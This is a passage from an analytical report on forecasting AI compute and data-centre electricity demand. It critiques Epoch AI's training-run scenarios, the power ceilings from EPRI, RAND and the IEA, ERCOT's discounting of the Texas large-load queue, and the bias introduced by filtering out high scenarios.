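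The conversion from dollars to power may err in the other direction. The aggressive scenario needs $13 trillion of hardware for its 700 GW, or about $19 billion per gigawatt. In the 2026 deal for Anthropic's TPU systems, investors committed $34.5 billion for a little over 1 GW. At that price, $13 trillion would buy hardware for less than 400 GW, and the draft scenario with a $2 trillion cluster would have needed about as much power as the final version does at $19 billion per gigawatt. One deal can't establish what hardware will cost in 2030, but a forecaster who had used its price might not have scaled down the draft scenario.

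The cost of the aggressive scenario seems harder to defend than its power. If the capex of the four largest spenders kept growing 70% a year from $730 billion in 2026, it would total about $7.7 trillion by the end of 2029, including buildings and equipment for other purposes. Epoch AI considers $13 trillion unlikely, but plausible if AI automates a large part of the world economy by 2030.

### What the revision changed

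The median scenario no longer continues the trend it is supposed to continue. Epoch AI starts from a cluster costing about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025. Five years of threefold annual growth would raise this to about $730 billion, whereas reaching the scenario's $200 billion requires growth of only 2.3 times a year. With the gains in price-performance and run length included, training compute would grow about 3.4 times a year, not the 4.6 times stated in the scenario's description. Starting from Grok 3's 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest run would reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 instead of 8 × 10^29.

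The aggressive scenario is closer to the old trend, since spending would have to grow by a factor of 3.2 a year to reach $1 trillion. On the stated starting point, a boom is needed mainly to prevent a slowdown, though the labels could be read to mean that past growth in spending leads to $200 billion and that a boom is needed to exceed that trend and reach $1 trillion. The median scenario is a forecast that growth will slow, and it may well be the better forecast, given the limits on chips and power.

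A limit on total power also doesn't determine which input to cut. The aggressive scenario needs so much power partly because it has 56 models near the frontier. The researchers chose to reduce investment, but they could have kept the $2 trillion cluster and roughly halved the compute of all the other runs relative to it, with about the same total. The choice matters little for counting models above 10^26 FLOP, because by 2030 the frontier is far beyond that threshold in every scenario. It matters a great deal for forecasting the largest run, whose size the researchers halved.

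A separate check on the largest run would have been stricter. Pilz and colleagues expect a $200 billion system to need 9 GW, so a $1 trillion system would need about 45 GW. That is nearly three times the top of the 4 to 16 GW range that Epoch AI's researchers produced with EPRI, and it equals the highest estimate in the 2024 analysis of how much power one developer could obtain across several sites. The aggressive scenario therefore depends on an extreme single run as well as an extreme total.

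### Where did the ceilings come from?

The projection of 100 GW comes from *Scaling Intelligence*, which Epoch AI's researchers were then writing with EPRI. It starts from about 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2025, a figure based on two estimates. For the first, the International Energy Agency and RAND both attributed about 15% of data centres' electricity use in 2024 to AI. Data centres used 415 TWh that year, or 47 GW on average, so AI's share was about 7 GW. Supplying that would take 10 GW of capacity if AI data centres run at 70% of capacity. For the second, Epoch AI counted chips to estimate 6 GW in mid-2024, then extended the growth in computing power to 2025 to get about 9 GW.

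The researchers then projected capacity to 2030 in four ways:

| Basis of the projection | Annual growth | World AI capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed Nvidia computing, less gains in efficiency | 64% | 120 GW |
| Possible growth in chip production | 70% | 140 GW |
| Hyperscalers' capex keeps growing as in 2025 | 40% | 100 GW |
| Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast of AI capex | 5% | 60 GW |

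The third figure, 100 GW, is less firm than it looks because it doesn't match either way of calculating 40% annual growth. If total capacity grew 40% a year from 10 GW, it would reach only 54 GW after five years. A note to the table instead has companies adding 14 GW in 2025 and increasing the amount they add by 40% each year, which leads to about 160 GW by the end of 2029. EPRI warns that the individual projections are not robust evidence, especially for the end of the decade, because most of them depend on investment continuing to grow fast.

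RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), a newsletter summary of its report, gives higher figures for the world's AI data centres, at 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030, with 10 GW added in 2025. Epoch AI cites RAND for a range of 45 to 327 GW but later writes that the highest estimate in the same report is around 700 GW, so the two statements can't both describe RAND's full range.

RAND's growth assumptions suggest an explanation. According to EPRI, RAND put AI capacity at 10.7 GW at the start of 2025 and used a growth rate of 70% a year. That was the middle value in Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for chip production, which ran from 30 to 100%. Starting from 10.7 GW, with 10 GW added in 2025, and letting the yearly additions grow at each of these rates gives:

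| Growth in yearly additions | End of 2027 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51 GW | 101 GW | 138 GW |
| 70% | 67 GW | 199 GW | 341 GW |
| 100% | 81 GW | 321 GW | 641 GW |

The middle row nearly matches RAND's 68 and 327 GW, so 327 GW is probably RAND's central projection, not its maximum. The estimate near 700 GW is then probably an upper case in which chip production doubles every year. The 45 GW figure fits none of these rows and may come from another organisation, since Epoch AI describes the range as several forecasts.

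Whether the aggressive scenario is plausible depends on which of these figures is used. The researchers chose $1 trillion because its power requirement was just within RAND's upper estimate. Even under that estimate, nearly all of the world's AI capacity would have to go to training, which they call plausible but unlikely. Had they used 327 GW as the ceiling, the largest cluster could have cost at most about $470 billion, or about $230 billion if half the power went to training, which is close to the median scenario.

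RAND's 327 GW and the 140 GW in EPRI's table also come from the same 70% growth rate. EPRI applies it to total capacity for five years. RAND's figures are consistent with applying it to the capacity added each year, for six years. In 2025 companies were adding about as much capacity as already existed, so under this method the total nearly doubles in the first year instead of growing by 70%. It reaches about 200 GW after five years, instead of 140, and about 340 GW after six. The gap between the published figures comes from the calculation method and the number of years, not from a disagreement about chip supply.

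### How independent are they?

Comparing a scenario with outside estimates is most informative when the estimates rest on different evidence, but here the evidence overlaps heavily. Epoch AI's researchers estimated how fast chip production could grow, RAND used that rate to forecast power demand, and Epoch AI then used RAND's forecast to limit its own scenarios. The white paper with EPRI cites the model-count report for the claim that all training will take about five times the compute of the largest run. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the same 30 to 100% range for growth in chip supply and arrives at more than 80 GW of new data centre demand in the US.

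The forecasts for single runs also share authors or sources. Pilz and colleagues note that their forecast of 9 GW for the leading system in 2030 matches an earlier estimate, but Pilz was also lead author of the RAND report it came from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes its range from EPRI's forecast.

Checking a scenario against a related forecast can still expose an inconsistency. If both assume the same supply of chips, training should not need more power than all of AI, but in the draft aggressive scenario it did. However, if chip production grows more slowly than Epoch AI estimated in 2024, the scenario and the ceiling will both be too high, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

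Other estimates vary widely. IFP, an American think tank, expects AI data centres worldwide to need over 130 GW of additional power by 2030. The *Technology Report* from Bain, a consultancy, puts global compute requirements at up to 200 GW. A forecaster can reasonably use the middle of such estimates for a central scenario. For an extreme scenario, the forecaster has to decide which estimates are real limits, and projections of demand rarely are.

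London Economics, another consultancy, ran a resource check in the opposite direction, starting from forecasts of electricity demand and asking whether there would be enough chips to use the power. According to CIO Dive, the American demand forecasts would require 90% of the world's chip supply through 2030. London Economics (2025) concluded that the forecasts exceed what chip makers could deliver, given demand elsewhere. This check can catch exaggerated electricity forecasts, but it also depends on a projection of chip production.

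The ceiling most independent of AI companies' demand would come from estimating which power plants and lines could be running by 2030. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) takes this approach, examining the permits, grid connections and transmission lines that limit the capacity available in the US.

### A floor and thirteen forecasts

For the conservative scenario, the researchers needed a lower limit, and they took it from construction. Bloomberg had reported a cluster of 400,000 Nvidia chips that was due for completion by mid-2026. At $3 million for each server of 72 chips, the hardware would cost:

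400,000 ÷ 72 × $3 million ≈ $17 billion

Investment of $30 billion allows for one more step up from projects already under way. Construction is good evidence that a cluster of that size will exist, but weaker evidence of how large the largest training run will be, because a developer can own a larger cluster and still choose a smaller run, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5. A truly pessimistic scenario would allow investment in the largest run to fall.

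The conservative scenario also needs regular updating. Microsoft's Fairwater site should have about 2.3 GW of computing equipment in 2028. That hardware would cost around $50 billion at the prices implied by Pilz and colleagues' projection. A forecaster applying the same criterion in late 2026 would therefore put the conservative scenario well above $30 billion, at least if one training run can use most of a site.

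As a last test, the researchers asked 13 Epoch AI staff on 24 March 2025 to forecast investment in the largest training run in 2028 and the number of models near the frontier in 2027. The staff gave a median and a 10th and 90th percentile for each. The chosen paths roughly pass through the average answers, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that the paths fit its researchers' judgement.

This agreement adds little independent support, because colleagues at one institute work from the same databases and have read the same analyses. Their forecasts also stop at 2027 and 2028, so they don't help in choosing between $1 trillion and $2 trillion as the limit for 2030. Some of the agreement also exists by design, since the researchers set near-frontier models in the aggressive scenario at 18% of all notable models mainly to match an earlier staff forecast from July 2024. A panel of outsiders from chip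 makers, utilities and investment firms would have been a better test, especially if it had made its forecasts before seeing the scenarios.

To explain why investment matters more than price-performance and run length, Epoch AI states in the report that uncertainty about investment spans a factor of about 300 in 2030. But investment in the final scenarios ranges from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of 33. The revision alone doesn't explain the difference, because the earlier upper value of $2 trillion would have given a factor of 67. The final upper value of $1 trillion is about 300 times the $3 billion spent on a leading cluster in early 2025, but the report gives no scenario in which investment stays at $3 billion.

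The error weakens the case for holding the other inputs fixed. The researchers put the uncertainty in hardware efficiency and run length at a factor of 3 to 10. That is minor next to a factor of 300, but on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 10 is about two-thirds as large as a factor of 33.

### A range of 7 to 1,436 TWh

Some forecasters publish scenarios without comparing the totals with present use. *Green AI Carbon Optimizer* (Chen, Gao and Zou, 2026) projects that AI will use between 7 and 1,436 TWh in 2030, a 200-fold range. By comparison, the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) reports that the highest published forecast for all data centres in 2030 is nearly seven times the lowest.

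Chen and colleagues used data from 26 models to fit a curve relating training energy to the number of parameters. They then assumed how fast models would grow, how fast hardware would improve and how many frontier runs would take place each year. To estimate total energy, they multiplied training energy by 663, the product of 51 to include inference, 1.3 for cooling and other overheads, and 10 for an "ecosystem" of upstream and downstream energy use.

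| Scenario | Growth in model size | Yearly cut in energy from better hardware | Frontier runs per year | Published total for 2030 | Without the ecosystem multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 10% | 20 | 1,436 TWh | 144 TWh |
| Moderate | 50% | 20% | 12 | 134 TWh | 13 TWh |
| High Efficiency | 30% | 30% | 8 | 24 TWh | 2.4 TWh |
| Green AI | 20% | 35% | 5 | 7 TWh | 0.7 TWh |

The last column should be compared with data centres' electricity use, because the multiplier covers energy used elsewhere. AI used about 62 TWh in 2024, if its share was 15% of the 415 TWh used by all data centres. The 12 to 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 would use 80 to 110 TWh a year, at OpenAI's ratio of about 1,100 watts each and 70% utilisation. Three of the four scenarios therefore put AI's electricity use in 2030 far below its 2024 level, and the highest is only modestly above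 the level at the end of 2025.

The results are so low because the fitted curve underestimates large training runs. It gives about 9 GWh for a model with 2 trillion parameters, the largest in the sample. EPRI reports that GPT-4 trained on a cluster drawing 22 MW for 90 to 100 days, which comes to about 50 GWh at full power. Even in the Baseline scenario, an average frontier run in 2030 would use about 140 GWh including overheads, whereas Grok 3 may have used up to 430 GWh in early 2025.

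The assumption about inference partly offsets this. Chen and colleagues assume that inference uses 50 times as much energy as training. The highest ratio EPRI cites is 3.5, from Facebook in 2022, and its figures for Google and OpenAI are much closer to an even split. Changing only the inference and ecosystem multipliers, which were assumed rather than measured, raises the Moderate scenario's result 19-fold, from 28 to 530 TWh.

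The totals can be read more favourably, because Chen and colleagues also call them "AI electricity demand" and the ecosystem multiplier happens to bring the model close to real use. Energy in the Baseline scenario grows by a factor of about 1.65 a year. Working backwards from 1,436 TWh at that rate gives roughly 70 TWh for 2024, near the actual 62. On this reading, the published totals are the right ones to test, but the multiplier serves as a correction factor, which Chen and colleagues never intended.

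The high end then exceeds the projection for all data centres in 2030, which *The Environmental Impact of AI Servers and Sustainable Solutions* (2026) gives as nearly 945 TWh. That alone doesn't rule it out, because 945 TWh is a forecast, not a limit. The World Resources Institute cites projections of up to 1,050 TWh for American data centres alone. At 70% utilisation, 1,436 TWh would require about 234 GW of capacity, which is more than EPRI's 140 GW but less than RAND's 327 GW. The scenario's growth rate also nearly matches the 64% that EPRI derives from installed chips. It is a fast scenario, and calling it a baseline is misleading.

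The low end is implausible on either reading. Even the published 7 TWh is about a ninth of AI's electricity use in 2024, and the High Efficiency scenario's 24 TWh is well under half. Either outcome would require companies to switch off most of the chips they already own or use them far less, yet Chen and colleagues assume that models keep growing. A forecaster could keep a scenario in which AI's electricity use falls, but it would have to assume a collapse in demand, because better hardware and slower growth in model size would not be enough.

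## How do energy forecasters decide which planned data centres will be built?

Developers must request grid power for a large data centre years in advance, so utilities and grid operators have long lists of planned sites, with a size and a start date for each. These lists can overstate future demand because developers don't intend to build every site they request power for. Applying costs little and getting connected takes a long time, so a developer that wants one site may apply to several utilities and build wherever it can get power first. Each utility sees only its own request, and if all of them count the project in full, their combined forecasts include its demand several times.

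### The Texas queue

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, has an extreme case of this problem. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025) reports that ERCOT's queue of large customers grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that by August 2026 the queue had reached about 474 GW across more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centres. The grid's record demand is a little over 90 GW.

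Few of these projects have got far. ERCOT (2026) sorted the queue by stage in April, when it held 445.8 GW:

| Stage | Requested load |
|---|---|
| Customer has submitted no studies | 321 GW |
| ERCOT is reviewing the studies | 93.7 GW |
| Customer has met the study requirements | 22 GW |
| Approved to draw power, not yet operating | 3.2 GW |
| Operating | 5.9 GW |

So nearly three-quarters of the load was backed by little more than an enquiry. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

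On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres in the queue. ERCOT responded by pausing approvals that let data centres and crypto mines of 75 MW or more start drawing power. It also paused Batch Zero, its first attempt to study many large projects together. In September, Abbott separately halted environmental permits for data centres. The state's environmental agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, which led to reports that the freeze was over. But as of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its pause on approvals. ERCOT must report its findings by 10 December, and the commission plans to discuss them a week later.

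### From requested to expected load

Forecasters reduce such a list in four ways. They can count only projects whose developers have signed a contract or put down money, multiply the rest by the share of past projects that developers completed, move the start dates back, and scale each request down to what similar sites have actually drawn. The last three combine into one formula:

expected load = requested load × completion rate × share of the request used

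The result enters the forecast some months after the date the developer gave.

A completion rate corrects for duplicate requests only on average. Suppose a developer asks for 1 GW in each of four regions and builds in one. If forecasters apply a completion rate of 25% in each region, their forecasts add up to the correct 1 GW. But the forecast will be 750 MW too low in the region where the developer builds, and 250 MW too high in each of the other three.

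E3's *Large loads and data centers* reports that some American utilities count only projects with signed agreements, while others run many simulations using probabilities for when large projects will be completed and whether they will be completed at all. Counting only signed agreements avoids most duplicates, since few developers will sign for the same project twice, but it leaves out projects that would have signed later. Simulations show planners the risk as well as the average. For example, if three independent 500 MW projects each have a 50% chance of needing power, the expected load is 750 MW, but there is a one-in-eight chance that all three will need it. That chance is higher if the same AI boom drives all three.

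ERCOT began using these methods after a 2023 Texas law required the state to consider load that has no signed connection agreement. ERCOT then had to accept letters from utility officers vouching for projects. In *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025) showed ERCOT's board that the utilities' figure for data centre growth by 2030 had risen from 30 GW to 78 GW in one year. Some of the rise came from 17 utilities answering ERCOT's survey instead of 7, but most of the new load rested on officers' letters. When ERCOT included such load in its report on future power supplies, it forecast a 6.2% shortfall in one critical hour of summer 2026.

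ERCOT then compared past requests with what had happened:

- Large customers due to start between 2022 and 2024 were about 220 days late on average. ERCOT moved start dates back by 180 days.
- Data centres due to start in those years drew 49.8% of the power requested. ERCOT cut all new data centre load to that percentage.
- Of the load that officers' letters had promised for 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025. ERCOT cut other load of this type accordingly.

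ERCOT doesn't apply the factors in the same way in every forecast. *2025 RTP Load Update* (Haesler, 2025) describes a version for planning transmission lines that counts contracted load in full and drops the delay. ERCOT also makes a much lower forecast of the energy it will collect fees on. The table shows how much of a 100 MW data centre each version counts.

| ERCOT forecast | Delay | With a signed contract | With an officer's letter |
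|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities' own figures | none | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Adjusted forecast (April 2025) | 180 days | 49.8 MW | 27.6 MW |
| Transmission planning (June 2025) | none | 100 MW | 27.6 MW |
| Fee income | 365 days | energy of 49.8 MW | energy of 10 MW |

The differences make sense given the consequences of each error. The transmission planners don't discount signed contracts, because a grid without enough lines can't serve those customers. For its budget, ERCOT wants income it can rely on, so it counts only a fifth of the load in the letters, then reduces that again for observed use. A reader who takes one of these figures as ERCOT's view of what developers will build could be wrong by a factor of almost three. For the whole grid, the utilities forecast 218 GW for 2031, and the transmission planners' version was 150 to 156 GW.

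### How good are the factors?

The factor for data centres rests on a small sample. Butler (2025), in *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*, lists data centres approved for 2,805 MW whose highest observed load was 1,397 MW, or 49.8% of the approved amount. ERCOT applied this ratio, drawn from less than 3 GW of data centres, to a forecast of 78 GW. Data centres also fill up gradually as their owners install equipment, so some of the unused capacity may only have been waiting for servers. Large AI sites may use more of their requested power than the older data centres in the sample, because their owners have bought expensive chips and want to keep them busy.

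Later data show no sign that customers have started using a larger share of the power they requested. ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview July 2026* (2026) reports that large customers approved for 9,456 MW had a combined peak of 4,370 MW, or 46%, that month. This isn't a direct test of the factor for data centres, because the figure includes crypto mines and factories and adds up each customer's own peak for the month. The April table gives a higher figure, 65%, for a similar ratio, probably because ERCOT measured operating load differently.

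Another weakness of the completion rate is that the missing 44.6% includes late projects as well as abandoned ones. ERCOT checked in February 2025 how much of the load due in 2024 was running. A project due in October 2024 that was 220 days late would have started in May 2025, after ERCOT's count. Using the rate for 2025 is reasonable, but using it for 2031 assumes the late projects will never be finished. The April version also delays every project by 180 days, so it partly counts the same lateness twice.

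### Texas changes its method

In 2026, the utilities' figures put peak demand at 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, the latter roughly four times the record. Requests in the territory of one utility, Oncor, account for about 110 GW of the 2032 figure, according to Texas Scorecard. ERCOT warned that the forecast "is not a prediction of what will be built." Its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gave the commission two ways to reduce the forecast. One was to apply a completion rate for data centres and similar customers due to start by March 2026. The other, which ERCOT preferred and the commission chose in June, was to count the projects in the top tier of Batch Zero.

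Batch Zero sorts projects by how far they have got. ERCOT (2026) defines its top tier, called base load, as mature projects that it has fully studied and that will get all the power they asked for. Projects in a second tier, studied load, enter a new study to find out how much the grid can reliably give them. The rest have to wait for a later batch. ERCOT's provisional count in September was:

| Tier | Projects | Requested load |
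|---|---|---|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded | 373 | 302.2 GW |

Developers had disputed some of the classifications, and ERCOT warned that the numbers would change, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). ERCOT must also check that projects in the first two tiers are ready to build, for instance by asking for permits and a lease or deed.

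Most customers had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt to enter the study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $50 million for a gigawatt, enough to deter a speculator who has only an option on some land, but hardly enough to deter a large AI company. At the prices in Anthropic's 2026 deals, the deposit is about a thousandth of the roughly $45 billion cost of a gigawatt of buildings and chips, so a rich developer could afford to hold places in several states.

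Forecasting from base load has an advantage over applying a completion rate, because planners can see where the load will be and which lines it needs. But it could overestimate or underestimate total demand. If base-load customers draw only half of what they ask for, as the earlier data centres did, 66.4 GW becomes about 33 GW. The method also leaves out the 127.9 GW in the second tier, some of which developers will surely build. If they built and fully used a quarter of it, they would add about 32 GW, roughly offsetting the shortfall in the first tier. The two errors need not cancel exactly, so a forecaster who wants an expected value should still apply a different completion rate to each tier.

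The pace of power plant construction offers a rough check on demand forecasts. Vegas and colleagues told the board that companies added more than 27 GW of gas plants in Texas over five years in the early 2000s, and almost 25 GW of wind and solar capacity in the three years to early 2025. The wind and solar plants produce well below their full capacity most of the time. Serving even 66.4 GW of steady new demand by 2030 would therefore require adding plants faster than Texas ever has, unless the new customers supply their own power.

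According to Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), a Hungarian report on the International Energy Agency's latest outlook, in August 2026 developers in the United States were planning about 180 GW of gas plants to supply data centres, though late turbine deliveries are holding the plants back. A site with its own plant may never need a grid connection, so a grid queue can miss real projects as well as include ones that will never be built. A long pause in Texas gives developers another reason to build off the grid or in another state. Either choice would reduce the Texas forecast more than it would reduce the world's total demand.

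### Would there be enough chips?

Discounting each project separately can still leave a national total that is too high. A data centre needs chips as well as power, and chip factories sell to the whole world, so a forecaster can test the total by converting it into chips:

chips needed = added load × share of it that serves AI chips ÷ power per chip (with overheads)

Dividing the result by the number of chips factories will make over the same years gives the share of world production the forecast requires.

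*Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (London Economics International, 2025) tested American forecasts against the world's supply of chips. It added up the projections of grid operators and other regional bodies that cover about 77% of the American power market, and calculated that this demand alone would take 90% of the world's chip supply through 2030, even with optimistic growth in production. If the rest of the country has data centre plans in proportion, the whole American forecast would need about 117% of world supply (90% ÷ 0.77).

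A forecast that needs more than all the world's chips can't come true. The size of the excess depends on the share of new chips that goes to the United States, which has about three-quarters of the computing in Pilz and colleagues' dataset. The forecasts are about 1.6 times too high if it also gets three-quarters of new chips, and 2.3 times too high if it gets half. Chips that replace older ones in existing buildings need no new connection, so counting them would make the excess larger.

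The main reason to doubt the test is that forecasts of chip production are also very uncertain. Pilz and colleagues expected a system of 2 million chips to need 9 GW in 2030 and to take between 1 and 27% of that year's production, so the chips made in 2030 alone could draw anything from 33 to 900 GW. The American forecasts would be far out of reach at 33 GW, but chip supply would not constrain them at 900 GW. London Economics' conclusion therefore depends on its projection of chip supply, and chip sales have since grown quickly. Its client, the Southern Environmental Law Center, had criticised the environmental effects of data centres, according to the American Public Power Association. The client's position is a reason to check the inputs, but it doesn't invalidate the arithmetic.

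A comparison with market analysts' reports in Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) also suggests that American utilities' forecasts overstate data centre demand, by roughly 25 GW. Neither test can identify which projects developers will abandon. A national forecaster can use both tests to scale down the total, but a utility deciding whether to build a particular power line still has to judge the projects one by one.

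### The International Energy Agency's method

The International Energy Agency (IEA) avoids most of the problems with queues of power requests by counting servers, because a developer who requests power for the same server in several places still buys it only once. The main input to its model is the number of servers sold worldwide each year. The IEA adds these sales to the existing stock, removes old machines, and estimates how much electricity the remaining servers use, including cooling and other overheads. Sales figures are less useful for the later years of a forecast because nobody has ordered the servers for 2030 yet.

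In its 2025 report, *Energy and AI*, the IEA projected that data centres would use about 945 TWh in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024. The chapter on electricity, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, sets this Base Case beside three others that vary AI uptake, efficiency and bottlenecks in the energy sector. They differ most clearly by 2035:

| Case | How it differs from the Base Case | Electricity use in 2035 |
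|---|---|---|
| Base Case | | about 1,200 TWh |
| Lift-Off | faster uptake of AI, fewer bottlenecks in supply | over 1,700 TWh |
| High Efficiency | the same demand for computing, met with better hardware and software | about 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | slower uptake of AI, tighter bottlenecks | about 700 TWh |

The IEA's highest case for 2035, 1,700 TWh, is about 2.4 times its lowest, 700 TWh. Published forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of seven, even though 2030 is five years closer. The IEA's cases show how much a few named assumptions change the result, not the full range of what could happen.

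The IEA has barely changed its central projection since. Its April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projects 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. Yet in the same period, technology companies increased their spending so much that five of them were investing more than the whole world spends on oil and gas production. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes the steady outlook to bottlenecks in the supply of energy and technology, which roughly offset the effect of stronger demand on the projection. The agency expects these bottlenecks to limit growth in the near term and sees room for higher demand later, so its adjustment mostly delays growth.

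### The 2026 outlook

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, raises the figure for 2030 slightly, to 1,000 TWh. This figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on policies that governments have adopted or announced. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment will persist and "moderate our outlook for data center electricity consumption." The IEA also notes that planned capacity in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceeds the peak demand that their grids can now support, and it doesn't expect developers to build all of it.

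The IEA now also tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite. Their estimated capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 GW in September 2026, and will reach about 50 GW once the owners finish them. At that growth rate, large AI sites would have 1,700 GW by September 2030. The world's data centres have about 120 GW today, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, and the IEA expects them to add another 120 GW by the end of the decade.

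About three-quarters of that addition, or 90 GW, would serve AI. The 93 sites are due to add about 33 GW, so satellite images confirm only about a third of the AI capacity in the outlook. More than 50 GW would have to come from sites outside the list, including some where nobody has started work. That is believable, since a developer with secured power can build a large site in about two years.

The IEA expects the world to have 240 GW of data centre capacity in 2030, and the Texas queue alone is about twice that. Even the base load of Batch Zero, at 66.4 GW, is more than half of the world's expected additions. The queue runs to 2033, so the periods don't match exactly, but Texas would need an improbable share of the world's data centres to fill even the queue's top tier by 2030.

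The IEA's central outlook of 1,000 TWh a year depends on assumptions about utilisation and investment as much as on the number of data centres built. Using 1,000 TWh in a year means drawing 114 GW on average, or 48% of the 240 GW of capacity. If the same data centres ran at 70%, the rate used earlier for AI data centres, they would consume about 1,470 TWh. The IEA also expects $4 trillion of investment related to data centres by 2030. Spread over 2026 to 2030, that is $800 billion a year, which requires annual growth of only about 12% from the $565 billion invested in 2025. The capex of the four largest spenders has lately been growing by about 70% a year. The outlook therefore assumes that spending growth will soon slow sharply, and 1,000 TWh is a low estimate for anyone who expects the boom to last.

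### How far do these totals limit training?

Data centres also run websites, store files and process payments, so only part of the IEA's total is for AI. In the April 2026 outlook, AI-focused data centres use 465 of the 950 TWh in 2030, three times as much as in 2025, according to Enlit World. That implies about 155 TWh in 2025, whereas an earlier estimate put AI's use in 2024 at about 62 TWh. The difference of about 93 TWh can't all be growth, because the consumption of all data centres rose by only about 70 TWh in 2025. The later figure probably includes everything that happens in an AI-focused building, whereas the earlier one was meant to cover only AI work, so a forecaster should not draw a trend through the two.

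To get from 465 TWh to the largest training run, a forecaster has to assume two more shares. Suppose training takes a third of AI's electricity, as in EPRI's even split between training, experiments and inference, and the largest run takes a fifth of that, as in Epoch AI's median scenario:

465 TWh × 1/3 × 1/5 = 31 TWh

A run that lasts half a year could then draw 7 GW on average. This would require nearly 9 GW of capacity, at one site or several, if the sites average 80% of their peak. That capacity is close to the median of EPRI's forecast for the largest run, so the two are compatible. The capacity would be about 5 GW if training's share were 20%, and about 13 GW if it were 50%.

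The total does little to rule out a larger run, because a developer can concentrate its resources. A 16 GW run lasting half a year would use about 56 TWh, or 12% of the electricity in AI-focused data centres. That share would be unusually high for one run, but the IEA's figures allow it. A 45 GW run of the same length, at the top of Epoch AI's 2024 range for what one developer could power across several sites, would use about 158 TWh, slightly more than the whole allowance for training.

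The IEA's outlook is a stricter test of the total for all training runs than Epoch AI's own check. Epoch AI's median scenario needs 50 GW for training throughout 2030, which comes to 307 TWh at 70% of full power and 438 TWh at full power. Training would take between two-thirds and nearly all of the 465 TWh that the IEA projects, leaving little for users and experiments. The scenario passed Epoch AI's check because Epoch AI compared it with 100 GW of AI capacity, which comes to more than 600 TWh a year at 70% use. Because the IEA's figure is a central projection that already allows for bottlenecks, exceeding it is a reason to give the scenario less weight, but only a limit on supply could justify dropping it.

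## How can filtering scenarios bias a forecast?

A forecaster who thinks a scenario requires too much power to be plausible can drop it or give it less weight. These choices can lead to very different forecasts, even if the threshold for too much power is the same.

Suppose each scenario i on a list has a probability p_i. A filter multiplies each probability by a weight w_i between 0 and 1, then divides by the total so that the new probabilities again sum to one:

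new p_i = (w_i × p_i) ÷ (w_1 × p_1 + w_2 × p_2 + …)

A hard filter gives each scenario a weight of 0 or 1, while soft weighting also allows values in between. Both methods then divide the weighted probabilities by their total so that they sum to 1. Lowering the weight of some scenarios therefore makes the others more probable, including those far below the ceiling.

In an invented example, a forecaster predicts the power capacity of the largest training run in 2030. The forecast is log-normal, with a median of 8 GW and a standard deviation of a factor of two, so about two-thirds of the probability lies between 4 and 16 GW and about 16% lies above 16 GW. The forecaster then concludes that no developer could get more than 16 GW. The table shows four ways to act on that conclusion.

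| Outcomes above 16 GW | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Chance of more than 16 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 8.0 GW | 25.0 GW | 40 GW | 15.9% |
| Give them 30% weight | 7.3 GW | 16.5 GW | 30 GW | 5.4% |
| Drop them | 7.0 GW | 14.3 GW | 15.6 GW | 0 |
| Replace them with 16 GW | 8.0 GW | 16.0 GW | 16 GW | 0 |

The hard filter lowers the median by only 1 GW, so someone who reads only the central forecast will hardly notice it. But it lowers the 95th percentile by more than 10 GW, to a point below the ceiling. The filter keeps 84.1% of the original probability and rescales it to 100%, so the new 95th percentile is the level that had 0.95 × 84.1% = 79.9% of the original probability below it. That level is 0.84 standard deviations above the original median, or 8 × 2^0.84 ≈ 14.3 GW.

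Even the small drop in the median is a mistake if the ceiling describes supply. A developer that wants 20 GW and can get only 16 will presumably train with 16. The hard filter spreads the probability of that case over everything from 1 GW upwards, as though a shortage of power made a small run more likely. The method in the last row of the table moves the probability above the ceiling to the ceiling itself, which leaves the median at 8 GW. Dropping a scenario makes more sense when its assumptions contradict one another, because then there is no nearby outcome to move it to.

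### Where the bias comes from

A forecaster who sets a ceiling based on current plans excludes futures in which those plans change. For example, a filter that allows only planned sites would drop every scenario with a 9 GW campus in 2030, even though a developer still has time to build one. Plans are also most likely to change in the scenarios the filter removes, because companies would order more chips and turbines if AI turned out to be more profitable than they expected.

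Forecasters tend to check the results that surprise them, and in AI those are mostly the high ones. Epoch AI's researchers, for instance, lowered the investment figures in their two higher scenarios and didn't change the conservative one. If errors in both directions are equally common, a forecaster who corrects only those that raise the result will produce forecasts that are too low on average.

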